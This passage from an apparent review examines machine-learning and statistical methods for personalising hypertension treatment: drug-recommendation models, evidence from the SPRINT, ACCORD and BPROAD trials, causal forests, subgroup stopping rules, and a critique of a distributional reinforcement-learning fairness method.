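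### Predicting the best drug from records

In *Personalized hypertension treatment recommendations by a data-driven model*, Hu, Huerta and colleagues (2023) built the Boston model from the records of 42,752 patients at Boston Medical Center. For each of seven drug types, they fitted a regression to predict future systolic pressure and used its coefficients to decide which patient characteristics mattered most. As in the New York study, the prediction for each drug was the average outcome of similar patients who had taken it. The model favoured the drug with the lowest predicted pressure, but kept the current prescription unless the expected improvement was large enough.

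The model's recommendations were predicted to lower systolic pressure by 14.2 mm Hg, compared with a recorded fall of 8.35 mm Hg under doctors' prescriptions, which Hu and colleagues describe as a 70% larger reduction. But the model's recommendation matched the doctor's prescription at only 29% of visits, so most of the improvement is a prediction about drugs that patients weren't taking. Stanton (2023), in the Boston University press release *New artificial intelligence program could help treat hypertension*, presented the 70% as something the model had achieved.

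The predictions for people taking several drugs are particularly implausible. Their recorded blood pressure fell by an average of 8.1 mm Hg, but the model predicted a fall of 14.3 mm Hg if they switched to a single drug. In the pooled trials, one drug lowered blood pressure by about 6 mm Hg less than two drugs did, so switching to one drug should usually raise it. People on one drug often have milder hypertension, and comparing similar patients may not have removed this difference.

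Choosing the drug with the lowest prediction also creates the same bias as the "up to" figure from Alberta. If seven drugs were equally good and the prediction errors were independent with a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg, the chosen drug would look 5.4 mm Hg better than average, close to the model's whole advantage of 5.9 mm Hg. Hu and colleagues accurately predicted the average result of continuing current treatment, at 8.31 mm Hg, but this doesn't test whether the model can identify a better drug for an individual.

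Clinicians also reviewed 350 recommendations and accepted 88% as reasonable. They rejected 19 because the model had replaced a drug combination with only one of the drugs in it. The review could catch unsuitable prescriptions but couldn't confirm the predicted fall in blood pressure.

Other teams used different scores with similar weaknesses. *Ensemble machine learning for personalized antihypertensive treatment* (Bertsimas, Borenstein and colleagues, 2020) used records from the same hospital and combined the votes of seven models to recommend a treatment. When the recommendation matched the prescription, the models' predictions explained 55–60% of the variation in a later blood-pressure score, though past blood pressure may account for much of that accuracy. The method also grouped alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers into one category, so it couldn't recommend amlodipine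 specifically.

Herzog and colleagues tested whether their model could predict which patients would reach their blood-pressure target without significant side effects on the drug they had received. Patients predicted to succeed did so 52% of the time, compared with 34% overall. The model may simply have identified patients who are easy to treat. Its recommendations also matched an older US guideline in 95.7% of cases. That guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor or ARB for people with kidney disease, a thiazide or calcium channel blocker for Black patients without kidney disease, and any of these four drug types for everyone else. Recommending an ACE inhibitor for every patient would have matched the guideline at least 96.7% of the time.

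*Pharmacogenomics-guided personalized therapy for hypertension* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 776 patients in which doctors adjusted one group's drugs using seven genetic variants. That group had better blood-pressure control and needed fewer drugs. The control group continued standard treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra prescription changes rather than the genetic information. But genetic prediction hasn't worked consistently. *Human essential hypertension* found no significant association between drug response and polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants.

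The HYPERMARKER trial is testing a machine-learning program that advises doctors on drug choice, in 400 patients. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment* (Chapman, Knikman and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, which combines clinical information with measurements of small molecules in the blood. Doctors in one group see its advice, while those in the other choose drugs as usual. The main outcome is the change in home systolic pressure over four weeks, so the trial can test whether the advice lowers blood pressure but not whether it prevents strokes.

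### Learning from the patient's response

A program can learn during treatment which drug works best for a patient. Negoescu, Bimpikis and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Learning of Patient Response Types*, studied chronic diseases in which a drug works for only some patients and no test identifies them beforehand. Their model uses the patient's condition and events such as relapses to update the probability that the drug works for that patient. They applied it to multiple sclerosis, where a doctor must decide how long to continue a drug that may not be working.

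The same approach can be illustrated for blood pressure. Suppose 40% of patients respond well to drug A. A large early fall in pressure occurs in 70% of responders and 20% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| Early result | Responders | Others | Probability of being a responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| No large fall | 120 | 480 | 20% |

Bayes' rule gives the probability after a large fall directly:

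P(responder | large fall) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.70

Researchers add the probability to the patient's state in the MDP. The program can then account for what a treatment will reveal as well as its immediate effect.

Suppose drug A lowers pressure by 12 mm Hg in responders and 3 in others, while drug B lowers it by 8 in everyone. At first, A's expected effect is only 6.6 mm Hg, so a program that optimizes one period at a time would select B. If pressure falls a lot on A, the drug's expected effect rises to 9.3 and the patient should stay on it. Otherwise, it drops to 4.8 and the patient should switch to B. Compared with using B throughout, trying A first is expected to lower pressure by 1.4 mm Hg less in the first period but by an average of 0.52 more in every later period, so its total benefit is greater after three more periods.

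This depends on how well the early result distinguishes responders. If a doctor compares one reading before treatment with one on drug A, and readings vary as much as the Swedish researchers assumed, a fall of more than 10 mm Hg would raise the probability that the patient is a responder from 40% to only 52%. The expected effect of A would then be about 7.7 mm Hg, still below B's. The doctor would choose B whatever the reading showed, so trying A first would be pointless. Repeated measurements could make it worthwhile.

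The program could use ancestry to set a starting probability that a patient will respond to a drug, then revise it based on the patient's own response. If 50% of one group and 30% of another respond to drug A, a person from the first group without a large early fall in blood pressure has a 27% chance of being a responder. A person from the second group with a large fall has a 60% chance. The program would continue the drug in the second person and stop it in the first, even though the first person's group has the higher response rate.

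Sundström suggested in an interview with The Hospitalist that patients could alternate between two drugs and measure their blood pressure at home. Robert Carey, who wrote an editorial on the trial, said doctors may find testing several treatments in turn too cumbersome. Repeating all four drugs would take more than a year. Comparing one drug from each of the two pairs, with two eight-week periods on each drug, would take about eight months and still test the choice that mattered most in the Swedish trial.

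## Who benefits from intensive blood-pressure treatment

Doctors must decide which drug to use and how far to lower a patient's blood pressure. Large randomised trials have compared a low target with a higher one and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Researchers have also used data from these trials to predict which patients gain most from the low target, but evidence that the predictions hold in other patients is weak.

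### SPRINT, ACCORD and BPROAD

The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) enrolled 9,361 people in the US aged 50 or over who had a systolic pressure of 130–180 mm Hg and a raised cardiovascular risk, for example because of heart disease, kidney disease or being 75 or older. The trial excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a systolic target below 120 mm Hg (intensive treatment) or below 140 mm Hg (standard treatment).

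*Effects of Intensive Blood-Pressure Control in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Cushman, Evans and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of the ACCORD blood-pressure trial, which tested the same targets in people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison in a larger Chinese trial, BPROAD.

| | SPRINT | ACCORD | BPROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
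| Participants | 9,361 without diabetes | 4,733 with type 2 diabetes | 12,821 with type 2 diabetes |
| Average age | 68 | 62 | 64 |
| Systolic pressure after a year, intensive and standard | 121 and 136 | 119 and 134 | 122 and 133 |
| Major cardiovascular events per year, intensive and standard | 1.65% and 2.19% | 1.87% and 2.09% | 1.65% and 2.09% |
| Hazard ratio for these events (95% interval) | 0.75 (0.64–0.89) | 0.88 (0.73–1.06) | 0.79 (0.69–0.90) |
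| Hazard ratio for death from any cause | 0.73 (0.60–0.90) | 1.07 (0.85–1.35) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) |

A hazard ratio of 0.75 means events occurred at a 25% lower rate on intensive treatment. SPRINT's sponsor ended the trial early, after a median follow-up of 3.3 years, because the benefit was clear. Compared with standard treatment, about 16 fewer people per 1,000 had a major cardiovascular event on intensive treatment, and 12 fewer died. But about 16 more had serious kidney injury or kidney failure, 9 more had seriously low blood pressure and 6 more had a serious fainting episode. Some of the kidney damage may be reversible. Injurious falls were equally common in both groups.

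In ACCORD, intensive treatment cut strokes by 41% but did not significantly reduce major cardiovascular events overall. The investigators attributed serious harms to blood-pressure drugs in 3.3% of people on intensive treatment and 1.3% on standard treatment.

These results don't show that the low target fails in people with diabetes. Patients on standard treatment had events about half as often as the researchers had expected, which made a benefit harder to detect. The confidence interval includes a 27% reduction, slightly more than SPRINT found. A simple comparison of the two hazard ratios gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the difference between the trials.

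### What later trials added

In BPROAD, intensive treatment reduced major cardiovascular events by 21%, which is good evidence that it can help people with diabetes. OPTIMAL-DIABETES compared the same two targets but found no significant reduction (Buzby, 2026). A preplanned pooled analysis still suggested a benefit. Intensive treatment therefore seems likely to benefit people with diabetes, although neither ACCORD nor BPROAD showed a clear reduction in deaths.

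People with kidney disease appear to get the same relative benefit as others. *Intensive BP Lowering Cuts CV Events Regardless of CKD Status* (Steinzor, 2026) describes an analysis of 27 trials in which each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by 15%. This prevented about 4.3 events per 1,000 person-years in people with kidney disease and 2.7 in people without it, because those with kidney disease had a higher starting risk. Intensive treatment also caused more lasting declines in kidney function, but not more kidney failure, according to *Intensive BP Control Cuts CV Risk Regardless of CKD Status* (Halpern, 2026).

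The balance of benefit and harm is less certain in advanced kidney disease. *SPRINT Treatment Among Adults With Chronic Kidney Disease* estimated how the trial's results would apply to patients in two US health systems. The overall benefit extended to patients with very poor kidney function, but intensive treatment was also associated with higher risks of heart failure, dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and acute kidney injury.

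Harms also differed greatly between trials. Serious acute kidney injury or failure affected 4.1% of people on intensive treatment in SPRINT, while the American College of Cardiology's *Blood Pressure Control Target in Diabetes* (2024) gives 0.06% for acute kidney injury in BPROAD. The gap probably reflects differences in how the trials defined and recorded kidney injury, as well as differences between their patients. A model trained on one trial to predict harm could be badly wrong in the other.

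### A score for benefit and a score for harm

Basu, Sussman and colleagues (2017), in *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment*, used data from the SPRINT trial to predict what each patient would gain or lose from the lower blood-pressure target. They fitted one regression model for cardiovascular events and another for serious harms such as fainting, low blood pressure and kidney injury. Both models allowed the effect of treatment to vary with characteristics such as age, smoking and cholesterol. For each patient, they predicted the risk under intensive and standard treatment and took the difference.

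Basu and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old Black man without diabetes whose blood pressure is 140/90. Intensive treatment lowers his predicted five-year risk of a cardiovascular event from 5.4% to 3.5%, but raises his risk of a serious harm from 3.5% to 5.5%. Whether he should choose it depends on how bad he considers a heart attack compared with, say, a fainting episode that puts him in hospital. Because people weigh these outcomes differently, Basu and colleagues kept the benefit and harm scores separate. Training a policy with a QALY reward requires one set of weights for everyone.

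Predictions of benefit are difficult to check because nobody receives both treatments. Researchers can instead group participants by predicted benefit and compare the two randomised treatments within each group. If the predictions are well calibrated, a group with a predicted risk reduction of 5 percentage points should show a reduction of about 5 points.

| Predicted benefit | SPRINT, predicted | SPRINT, observed (95% interval) | ACCORD, predicted | ACCORD, observed (95% interval) |
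|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.6 (−0.7 to 1.8) | −1.8 | −2.1 (−5.8 to 1.6) |
| Middle | 1.8 | 1.3 (0.0 to 2.6) | 2.0 | −1.3 (−4.7 to 2.1) |
| Highest | 5.2 | 4.2 (1.8 to 6.6) | 5.6 | 8.1 (4.6 to 11.5) |

The figures are reductions in five-year risk in percentage points, and a negative number means more events on intensive treatment. The SPRINT results are a weak test because the model was trained on the same people. ACCORD is a better test, and the highest group there had a much larger risk reduction than the other two. The harm score was less accurate in ACCORD, where the observed increase in serious harms exceeded the prediction by more than 2 percentage points in all three groups.

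Basu and colleagues also report a formal calibration test, but it compares predicted and observed event rates rather than treatment effects.

The ACCORD results also have data problems. Basu and colleagues list 49 current smokers among the 4,498 participants they analysed, whereas Cushman and colleagues report 626 in the full trial. The analysis left out only 235 people, too few to explain the gap. The gap matters because smoking is a factor in both scores. The published benefit formula for people with diabetes also seems to contain an error. If the man in the example had diabetes, the formula would put his five-year risk above 99.9% on either treatment.

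### How a causal forest estimates benefit

A regression model can find only the kinds of differences that its formula allows. A causal forest searches more freely. It estimates the average benefit for people with characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[ Y(standard) − Y(intensive) | X = x ]

Y is 1 if a person would have an event on that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a positive τ means that intensive treatment prevents events. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

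1. The program draws a random sample of trial participants and splits it in half.
2. It uses the first half to build a decision tree. It tries questions such as "Is the patient 75 or over?" and keeps the one that best separates people with different treatment effects. It then divides each group again until the groups are small.
3. It sorts the second half of the sample into the same groups and uses only these people to estimate the effects.
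4. It repeats the process with thousands of new samples.
5. For a new patient, it gives the most weight to participants who often fell into the same group as that patient. The estimated benefit is roughly their weighted event rate on standard treatment minus the rate on intensive treatment.

Trees that use separate halves in steps 2 and 3 are called honest. The halves are kept separate because the program chose questions that produced large differences in the first half, and some of those differences were due to chance. *Therapeutic target of high fresh frozen plasma to red blood cell ratio*, a study of trauma patients, used 5,000 honest trees.

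Honesty reduces this bias, but the estimates can still be very uncertain. Suppose a group contains 50 people on each treatment, with five events on standard treatment and three on intensive. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 15. Averaging thousands of trees smooths the estimates but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few patients.

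A more flexible method, such as a causal forest, isn't always better than regression. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* tested both methods on the choice between two types of diabetes drug. In separate patient records, regression was substantially better at finding groups with a clinically important benefit from one of the drugs.

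### Training on one trial and testing on the other

*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky et al., 2021) tests whether any of five rules can rank patients in SPRINT and ACCORD by benefit. Two of the rules were established risk scores. The researchers trained the remaining three on one trial and tested them on the other.

For each rule, they took the top-ranked fraction u of patients and calculated how much more those patients benefited than average:

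TOC(u) = average benefit in the top fraction u − average benefit in everyone

If the top-ranked half of patients gained 4 percentage points on average and all patients gained 2 on average, TOC(0.5) would be 2 percentage points. The final score, AUTOC, averages TOC over all fractions from 0 to 1. A rule that ranks patients no better than chance has an expected score of zero.

| Rule | Score in SPRINT (95% interval) | Score in ACCORD (95% interval) |
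|---|---|---|
| Causal survival forest | 1.6 (−4.1 to 7.3) | −3.6 (−15.3 to 8.1) |
| Cox regression that predicts benefit | 4.3 (−2.1 to 10.6) | 8.6 (−3.2 to 20.4) |
| Random forest that predicts risk | 3.5 (−3.6 to 10.5) | 1.4 (−10.0 to 12.7) |
| Framingham score | 2.5 (−2.8 to 7.8) | 5.5 (−1.6 to 12.6) |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 2.1 (−4.2 to 8.5) | −3.3 (−13.2 to 6.6) |

None of the scores differs significantly from zero. Yadlowsky and colleagues also corresponded with the teams behind two earlier studies, including Basu's, and found problems in methods or reporting that tend to invalidate some of their findings. The apparent success of Basu's benefit score in ACCORD is therefore weak evidence for using it to choose treatment.

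But the intervals are wide, and patients may still differ in ways these trials were too small to detect. SPRINT recorded 562 major cardiovascular events. If these were divided evenly between two groups of patients, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if treatment cut events by about 41% in one group and 5% in the other. Its planned subgroup analyses found no significant differences, but they could easily have missed smaller ones.

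Searching for more complicated groups of patients makes chance findings more likely. *Some methods for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation in high-dimensions* (2017) applied two methods to SPRINT data. In the first method's results, older patients appeared to gain more than younger ones among people with high triglycerides (a type of blood fat). The second method estimated that intensive treatment raised risk by 21% in people with very high levels of protein in their urine. Doctors found the first method's estimates more plausible, but confirming them would require data from new patients.

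### Treating the highest risk or the highest benefit

Ranking patients by risk or by absolute benefit gives the same order if treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. The orders differ when some high-risk patients respond poorly.

Suppose a clinic can offer intensive treatment to 100 people and must choose between two groups of that size.

| Group | Risk on standard treatment | Estimated relative reduction | Events prevented if the estimate is right | Events prevented if the true reduction is 25% in both |
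|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1 | 5 |
| B | 12% | 25% | 3 | 3 |

Choosing by estimated benefit favours group B. This prevents two more events than choosing by baseline risk if the estimates are right, but two fewer if group A's weak response was a chance finding. Estimated benefit is therefore the better guide only when the estimated differences in response are reliable. The trials' estimates aren't yet reliable enough, so baseline risk remains the safer basis for choosing whom to treat, provided doctors also consider harms.

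*The High-benefit Approach* argues for choosing patients by estimated benefit, and uses a causal forest trained on SPRINT as an example. It compares this with treating everyone whose systolic pressure is at least 130. This is a weak comparison because, under the US guideline, treatment at 130–139 already depends partly on cardiovascular risk. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the effect of intensive treatment among Black participants varied with whether they lived alone. The difference could be real, perhaps related to support at home, but it needs testing in another trial before it affects treatment.

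Patients can get a larger absolute benefit from treatment without responding more strongly to it. *Triglyceride-glucose index, CKM stage, and absolute benefit of intensive blood pressure control* found the clearest pattern of fewer deaths with intensive treatment among SPRINT participants who had advanced cardiovascular, kidney and metabolic disease and a high score on a marker of insulin resistance. But the relative effect of treatment did not differ significantly by disease stage. The researchers present the result as a difference in absolute risk and don't claim to have found a group that responds better.

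Benefit and harm also tend to occur in the same people. In SPRINT, Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between predicted benefit and predicted harm. Withholding intensive treatment from everyone with a high predicted risk of harm would therefore deny it to many of the people who stand to benefit most.

### When the average hides harm

Suppose a policy of intensive treatment gives 80% of patients an extra 0.05 QALYs and costs the other 20% 0.08 QALYs. The average effect is

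0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.024 QALYs

A trial that measured only the policy's average effect could correctly show a benefit, even though the policy harms one patient in five. With 10,000 participants and an assumed standard deviation of 0.4 QALYs between patients, the trial would have about an 85% chance of finding a significant average gain.

The same trial could easily detect the harm if the researchers knew which patients to examine and had enrolled enough of them. The table shows the results when either condition isn't met.

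| Situation | People in the group examined | Average effect in that group | Chance of detecting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records identify the harmed patients exactly | 2,000 | −0.08 | 99% |
| Only half of the group examined are harmed patients | 2,000 | −0.015 | 13% |
| The trial enrols few patients of the harmed type | 200 | −0.08 | 29% |

In the last case, the harmed patients make up only 2% of the trial, so the trial's average gain rises to 0.047 QALYs. That is nearly twice the gain the policy would produce in a population where such patients make up 20%.

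Real data on harms are often this sparse. *The Effects of Intensive Blood Pressure Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* divided SPRINT participants by cardiovascular risk. In the lowest-risk group, the hazard ratio for seriously low blood pressure with intensive treatment was 2.88 (confidence interval 0.58 to 14.29), so intensive treatment could have almost halved the risk or multiplied it by about 14.

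### A stopping rule for subgroups

Trials usually have rules for ending treatment early if it proves harmful. In ACCORD, an independent committee checked the main outcome 11 times and total deaths 7 times against formal limits. But these limits apply to the whole trial population, so harm to a few patients can go undetected when most patients benefit.

According to *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023), a better stopping rule should be likely to stop a trial if treatment harms any group, and should rarely stop it when no group is harmed. In one simulation, treatment had no effect on the majority but seriously harmed a small minority. A standard rule based on the average effect stopped the trial less than 20% of the time.

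To meet both requirements, researchers need to define the groups before the trial, using information available when patients enrol, and recruit enough people from each. They also have to record harms such as fainting and kidney injury promptly, because waiting for strokes or deaths could take years. They should also decide whether harm in one group ends the trial for everyone or only for that group.

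The limits must also allow for repeated testing. If researchers test ten separate groups once each, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm per test, they have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per test brings the total back to about 2.5%. In the example above, the trial would still have a 95% chance of detecting harm in the 2,000 correctly identified patients. With only 200 such patients, the stricter threshold would reduce the chance of detecting harm from 29% to 8%, so the trial would still need to recruit enough patients.

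### Frail and multimorbid patients

Old age alone is not a good reason to rule out intensive treatment. SPRINT included 2,636 people aged 75 or over. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that intensive treatment cut their major cardiovascular events by 34% and deaths by 33%. The pattern of harms was similar to that in the trial as a whole.

These participants were healthier than many patients of the same age. SPRINT did not enrol people living in nursing homes or assisted-living facilities, and ACCORD excluded people with other serious illnesses. Researchers set such limits for practical and ethical reasons, since frail patients may find frequent visits difficult and may die of something else before treatment can help them. In SPRINT, the difference in deaths took about two years to appear, but a fall in blood pressure can make someone faint within days.

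An 82-year-old nursing-home resident with diabetes, a previous stroke and poor kidney function would have been ineligible for SPRINT, which excluded nursing-home residents and people with diabetes or a previous stroke. She would also have been too old for the main phase of ACCORD, which had an upper age limit of 79, and her kidney function would probably have ruled her out too. A policy trained on these trials could still recommend a blood-pressure target for her, but the recommendation would be based on results from healthier people.

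## Learning policies for groups with different risks

A single treatment policy can leave some patients much worse off than others of similar age and risk. Chen and Marrero try to narrow these gaps with a program that sorts simulated patients into three risk groups, then moves each patient's estimates toward those of the group's best performer. They report gains of up to 2.3 QALYs for the patients who were doing worst, far more than better treatment choices produced in related hypertension models. Much of this gain probably comes from the raised estimates rather than from better health.

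### Learning a range of outcomes

Suppose treatment A gives every patient 15 QALYs, while treatment B gives 18 to three-quarters of patients and 6 to the rest. Both average 15, and ordinary Q-learning stores only the average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability of each possible total, so it can tell the two treatments apart. Its version of the Bellman equation describes whole distributions:

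Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ · Z(s′, a′)

Here Z(s, a) is the patient's uncertain total of discounted QALYs after treatment a in state s.

The program stores these probabilities on a grid of possible totals, such as 10, 11 and 12. Suppose the next state has a 25% chance of a total of 10 QALYs and a 75% chance of 20. A healthy year on one standard dose is worth 0.998, so the totals become 0.998 + 0.97 × 10 = 10.698 and 0.998 + 0.97 × 20 = 20.398. Since 10.698 lies between two grid points, the program assigns 69.8% of its probability to 11 and the rest to 10. A neural network learns to predict the resulting probabilities.

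Chen and Marrero's program still picks the treatment with the highest average, so it would rate A and B equally. It uses the distributions to compare patients.

### Pulling patients toward the best performer

The simulated population represents 16.7 million Black and white US adults aged 50 to 54 who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Treatment continues until death, whereas the other hypertension models stop after ten yearly decisions. The researchers formed the low-, intermediate- and high-risk groups with k-means clustering, which groups people with similar measurements. They chose three groups because adding more improved the fit only slightly.

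The program first learns a distribution for each patient separately. In each group, the patient with the highest expected QALYs becomes the reference. Training then continues with a penalty on differences within the group:

loss = prediction error + λ · W(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)

Patients i and j are the two whose distributions differ most, W is the distance between those distributions, and λ is the penalty weight, set to 0.1.

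For example, patient i might have a 10% chance of 10 QALYs and a 90% chance of 20, while patient j's chances are 30% and 70%. Their averages are 19 and 17 QALYs. Chen and Marrero call W the 2-Wasserstein distance, which would be about 4.5 here. But their formula compares cumulative probabilities and gives 0.63, so W can't be read as a number of QALYs.

After each update, the program compares the patient's new estimate with the reference:

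1. If the distance is below a tolerance of 0.01, it accepts the new estimate.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a blend of the patient's new and previous estimates that meets the tolerance.
3. If no blend does, it discards the new estimate and mixes 90% of the previous one with 10% of the reference patient's.

### The reported gains

The table compares this "boosted" method with ordinary Q-learning and with the same distributional method without alignment. Each row describes one patient rather than a group average.

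| Risk group and patient | Q-learning | Distributional, no alignment | Boosted | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, most resilient | 27.44 | 32.35 | 32.35 | 0.00 |
| Low, median | 26.12 | 31.62 | 32.19 | 0.57 |
| Low, most vulnerable | 24.30 | 29.75 | 31.82 | 2.07 |
| Intermediate, most resilient | 22.57 | 26.63 | 26.63 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate, median | 21.09 | 26.08 | 26.35 | 0.27 |
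| Intermediate, most vulnerable | 19.43 | 24.46 | 26.26 | 1.80 |
| High, most resilient | 15.54 | 19.78 | 19.78 | 0.00 |
| High, median | 14.18 | 18.64 | 19.63 | 0.99 |
| High, most vulnerable | 11.98 | 17.06 | 19.37 | 2.31 |

For the most vulnerable patient in the high-risk group, QALYs rise from 17.06 to 19.37, and the most resilient patients lose none. The result for the resilient patients depends on the settings. Raising the share of the previous estimate in step 3 from 90% to 95% lowers the QALYs of the most resilient high-risk patient from 19.78 to 18.84. Every change the researchers made to the tolerance or the mixing weights, in either direction, lowered the result for all nine patients, so the published settings may be the ones that happened to score best.

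### Learned estimates or simulated outcomes?

Chen and Marrero don't state whether these QALYs are the program's own estimates or the outcomes of new simulated patients who followed the finished policy. This matters because step 3 can raise an estimate without changing anyone's treatment. Starting from 17.06, one such step gives 0.9 × 17.06 + 0.1 × 19.78 = 17.33, and eighteen in a row would give 19.37, the figure in the table. The gain could therefore have come from step 3 alone, even if the policy prevented no strokes, but this calculation doesn't prove that it did.

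Several details suggest that the table contains learned estimates. The accompanying graph is labelled "learned" QALY distributions, and the researchers list as a limitation that their constraints act on learned distributions. The table also has no standard errors. An appendix describes simulating 55,000 lives to evaluate a policy, but doesn't connect them to the table.

The numbers are also too high to be discounted outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.97, someone who lived forever in full health would gain only 33.3 QALYs, and forty years in full health would give 23.5 QALYs. To reach 32.35, a 52-year-old would need about 116 more years in full health. The researchers label the results as discounted, but the figure would be more believable as undiscounted life expectancy, so they may have left out the discounting.

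However, if every estimate had met the tolerance, the averages within a group could differ by only about 0.06 QALYs under the published formula. The boosted results differ by 0.37 to 0.53 QALYs, so either the alignment was incomplete or the table reports something else.

Results also differ between runs that should be equivalent, and the difference is unexplained. The researchers tried two other distance measures and included runs with a penalty weight of zero, where the choice of measure should not matter. In those runs, the most vulnerable low-risk patient had 26.37 and 26.02 QALYs, compared with 29.75 in the main table. Some other part of the training may have changed, but the gap of more than 3 QALYs is larger than any gain from alignment.

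Chen and Marrero's convergence proof concerns the distance between a learned distribution and the reference. It can't guarantee anything about health, although they present it as a guarantee that an update will never worsen a patient's outcomes. To find out whether patients benefit, they would need to hold the policies fixed, run them on new simulated lives and compare the results.

### Could treatment add two QALYs?

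In the ten-year model by Garcia and colleagues, people with stage 1 hypertension gained the most over the guideline, but only 0.07 QALYs each. A lifetime of treatment could gain more. If the stage 1 gain recurred for four decades and doubled every decade as patients' risk rose, the total after discounting would be 0.58 QALYs, still well short of 2. Even that assumption is generous, because an older person loses fewer years to an event.

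The comparison isn't exact because Garcia and colleagues report averages, while Chen and Marrero report the worst-off patient in each group, who may have more to gain. The alternatives also differ, and a program that has learned badly could treat someone much worse than the guideline would. Chen and Marrero don't compare the boosted policy with guideline care, so their results can't show whether it would be an improvement.

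The low-risk group provides a stricter check. According to the researchers, boosting shifted this group toward milder treatment. In their simulator, taking fewer drugs never lowers the risk of a heart attack or stroke, so milder treatment directly helps only by reducing the drug burden. Five standard doses reduce quality of life by 0.010 QALYs a year, or at most 0.33 QALYs over an endless life after discounting. Stopping all five could not alone produce the reported gain of 2.07 QALYs. The policy might also have moved treatment to the years or health conditions where it prevents more heart attacks and strokes, but the researchers don't report this, and it would have to prevent a great many to explain the gain.

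The Q-learning results are also suspicious. They are 4.1 to 7.5 QALYs below the boosted results, whereas the policies Marrero and Yi learned from 100,000 lives per patient came within 0.007 QALYs of the optimum. Chen and Marrero used only 42 lives per patient. If the estimates started at zero, training on so few lives could have left them far too low even when the recommended treatment was reasonable.

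Alignment could still help when data are this scarce. Few of a patient's 42 simulated lives may include a stroke, so learning from similar patients would make the estimates less erratic. If learning were perfect, alignment couldn't help, because each patient would already have their own best treatment and a penalty could only move the policy away from it.

The reference patient may not be a good model to copy. The simulator gives everyone the same response to a dose, so she probably does best because she has a lower risk or a longer life expectancy than the others. Copying her treatment could leave a sicker patient with too few drugs.

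### Equal treatment, equal benefit or equal outcome

*Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes an ideal in which people with similar characteristics receive similar treatment. Chen and Marrero aim for similar outcomes instead. A third goal is equal benefit, where treatment helps each person by the same amount.

Suppose a clinic can give four standard doses to each pair of patients. Patient A has a 10% ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and patient B has a 20% risk. Each dose cuts the remaining risk by 15%, roughly the effect in Chen and Marrero's simulator.

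| Aim | Doses for A and B | Risk after treatment, A and B | Reduction in percentage points, A and B | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 2 and 2 | 7.2% and 14.5% | 2.8 and 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Equal benefit, as near as possible | 3 and 1 | 6.1% and 17.0% | 3.9 and 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Equal outcome | 0 and 4 | 10.0% and 10.4% | 0 and 9.6 | 9.6 |

Equal benefit oddly gives more drugs to the healthier patient. Equal outcome prevents the most events here, because B has more risk to remove and the drugs work equally well in both patients. If each dose cut B's risk by only 2%, four doses would lower it from 20% to 18.4%. Under equal outcome, the clinic would still leave A untreated, and the patients' combined risk would fall by 1.6 points, whereas giving each patient two doses would lower it by 3.6.

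Aiming for similar outcomes is reasonable when the gap comes from care, for example because one patient sees a doctor less often and goes without treatment she needs, but not when it comes from illness that treatment can't remove. Chen and Marrero recognise part of this problem and form risk groups, because it may be neither clinically nor ethically desirable to align a 45-year-old with mild hypertension with an 80-year-old who has several diseases. But patients within a group still differ in risk and life expectancy, and aligning their estimates can hide those differences from a doctor.

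Boosting narrowed differences within each group but widened the gap between the low-risk and intermediate groups. Before boosting, the worst-off patient in the low-risk group was 3.1 QALYs ahead of the best-off patient in the intermediate group. After boosting, the gap was 5.2 QALYs. The researchers suggest replacing fixed groups with a penalty that depends on how similar two patients are, which would avoid such sharp boundaries.

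A program can also achieve equality by making everyone worse off. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* warns that fairness constraints on prediction models often fail to improve the model for any group and can worsen it for all. One of Chen and Marrero's runs, which used a different distance measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), is an example of equality at everyone's expense. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 narrowed the gap in the high-risk group from 1.83 to 0.25 QALYs, but the most resilient patient's QALYs fell from 17.96 to 13.62 and the most vulnerable patient's fell from 16.13 to 13.37.

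In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) deny that an algorithm must perform equally well for everyone. They defend algorithms that work better for traditionally disadvantaged groups, and argue that moral judgement should not focus on the fairness of the algorithm's decisions. Their argument is persuasive for a tool that offsets poorer care elsewhere. In hypertension, it would favour asking whether a policy narrows avoidable differences in care, even if the policy works better for some groups than for others.

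In a simulator, a better measure would be the gap between each patient's result under the policy and the best result possible for that patient. Garcia and colleagues' exact method could compute that best result. A large gap would identify a patient whom the policy treats badly, without counting sicker patients as failures just because their results are worse.

### Training on one patient, a cluster or everyone

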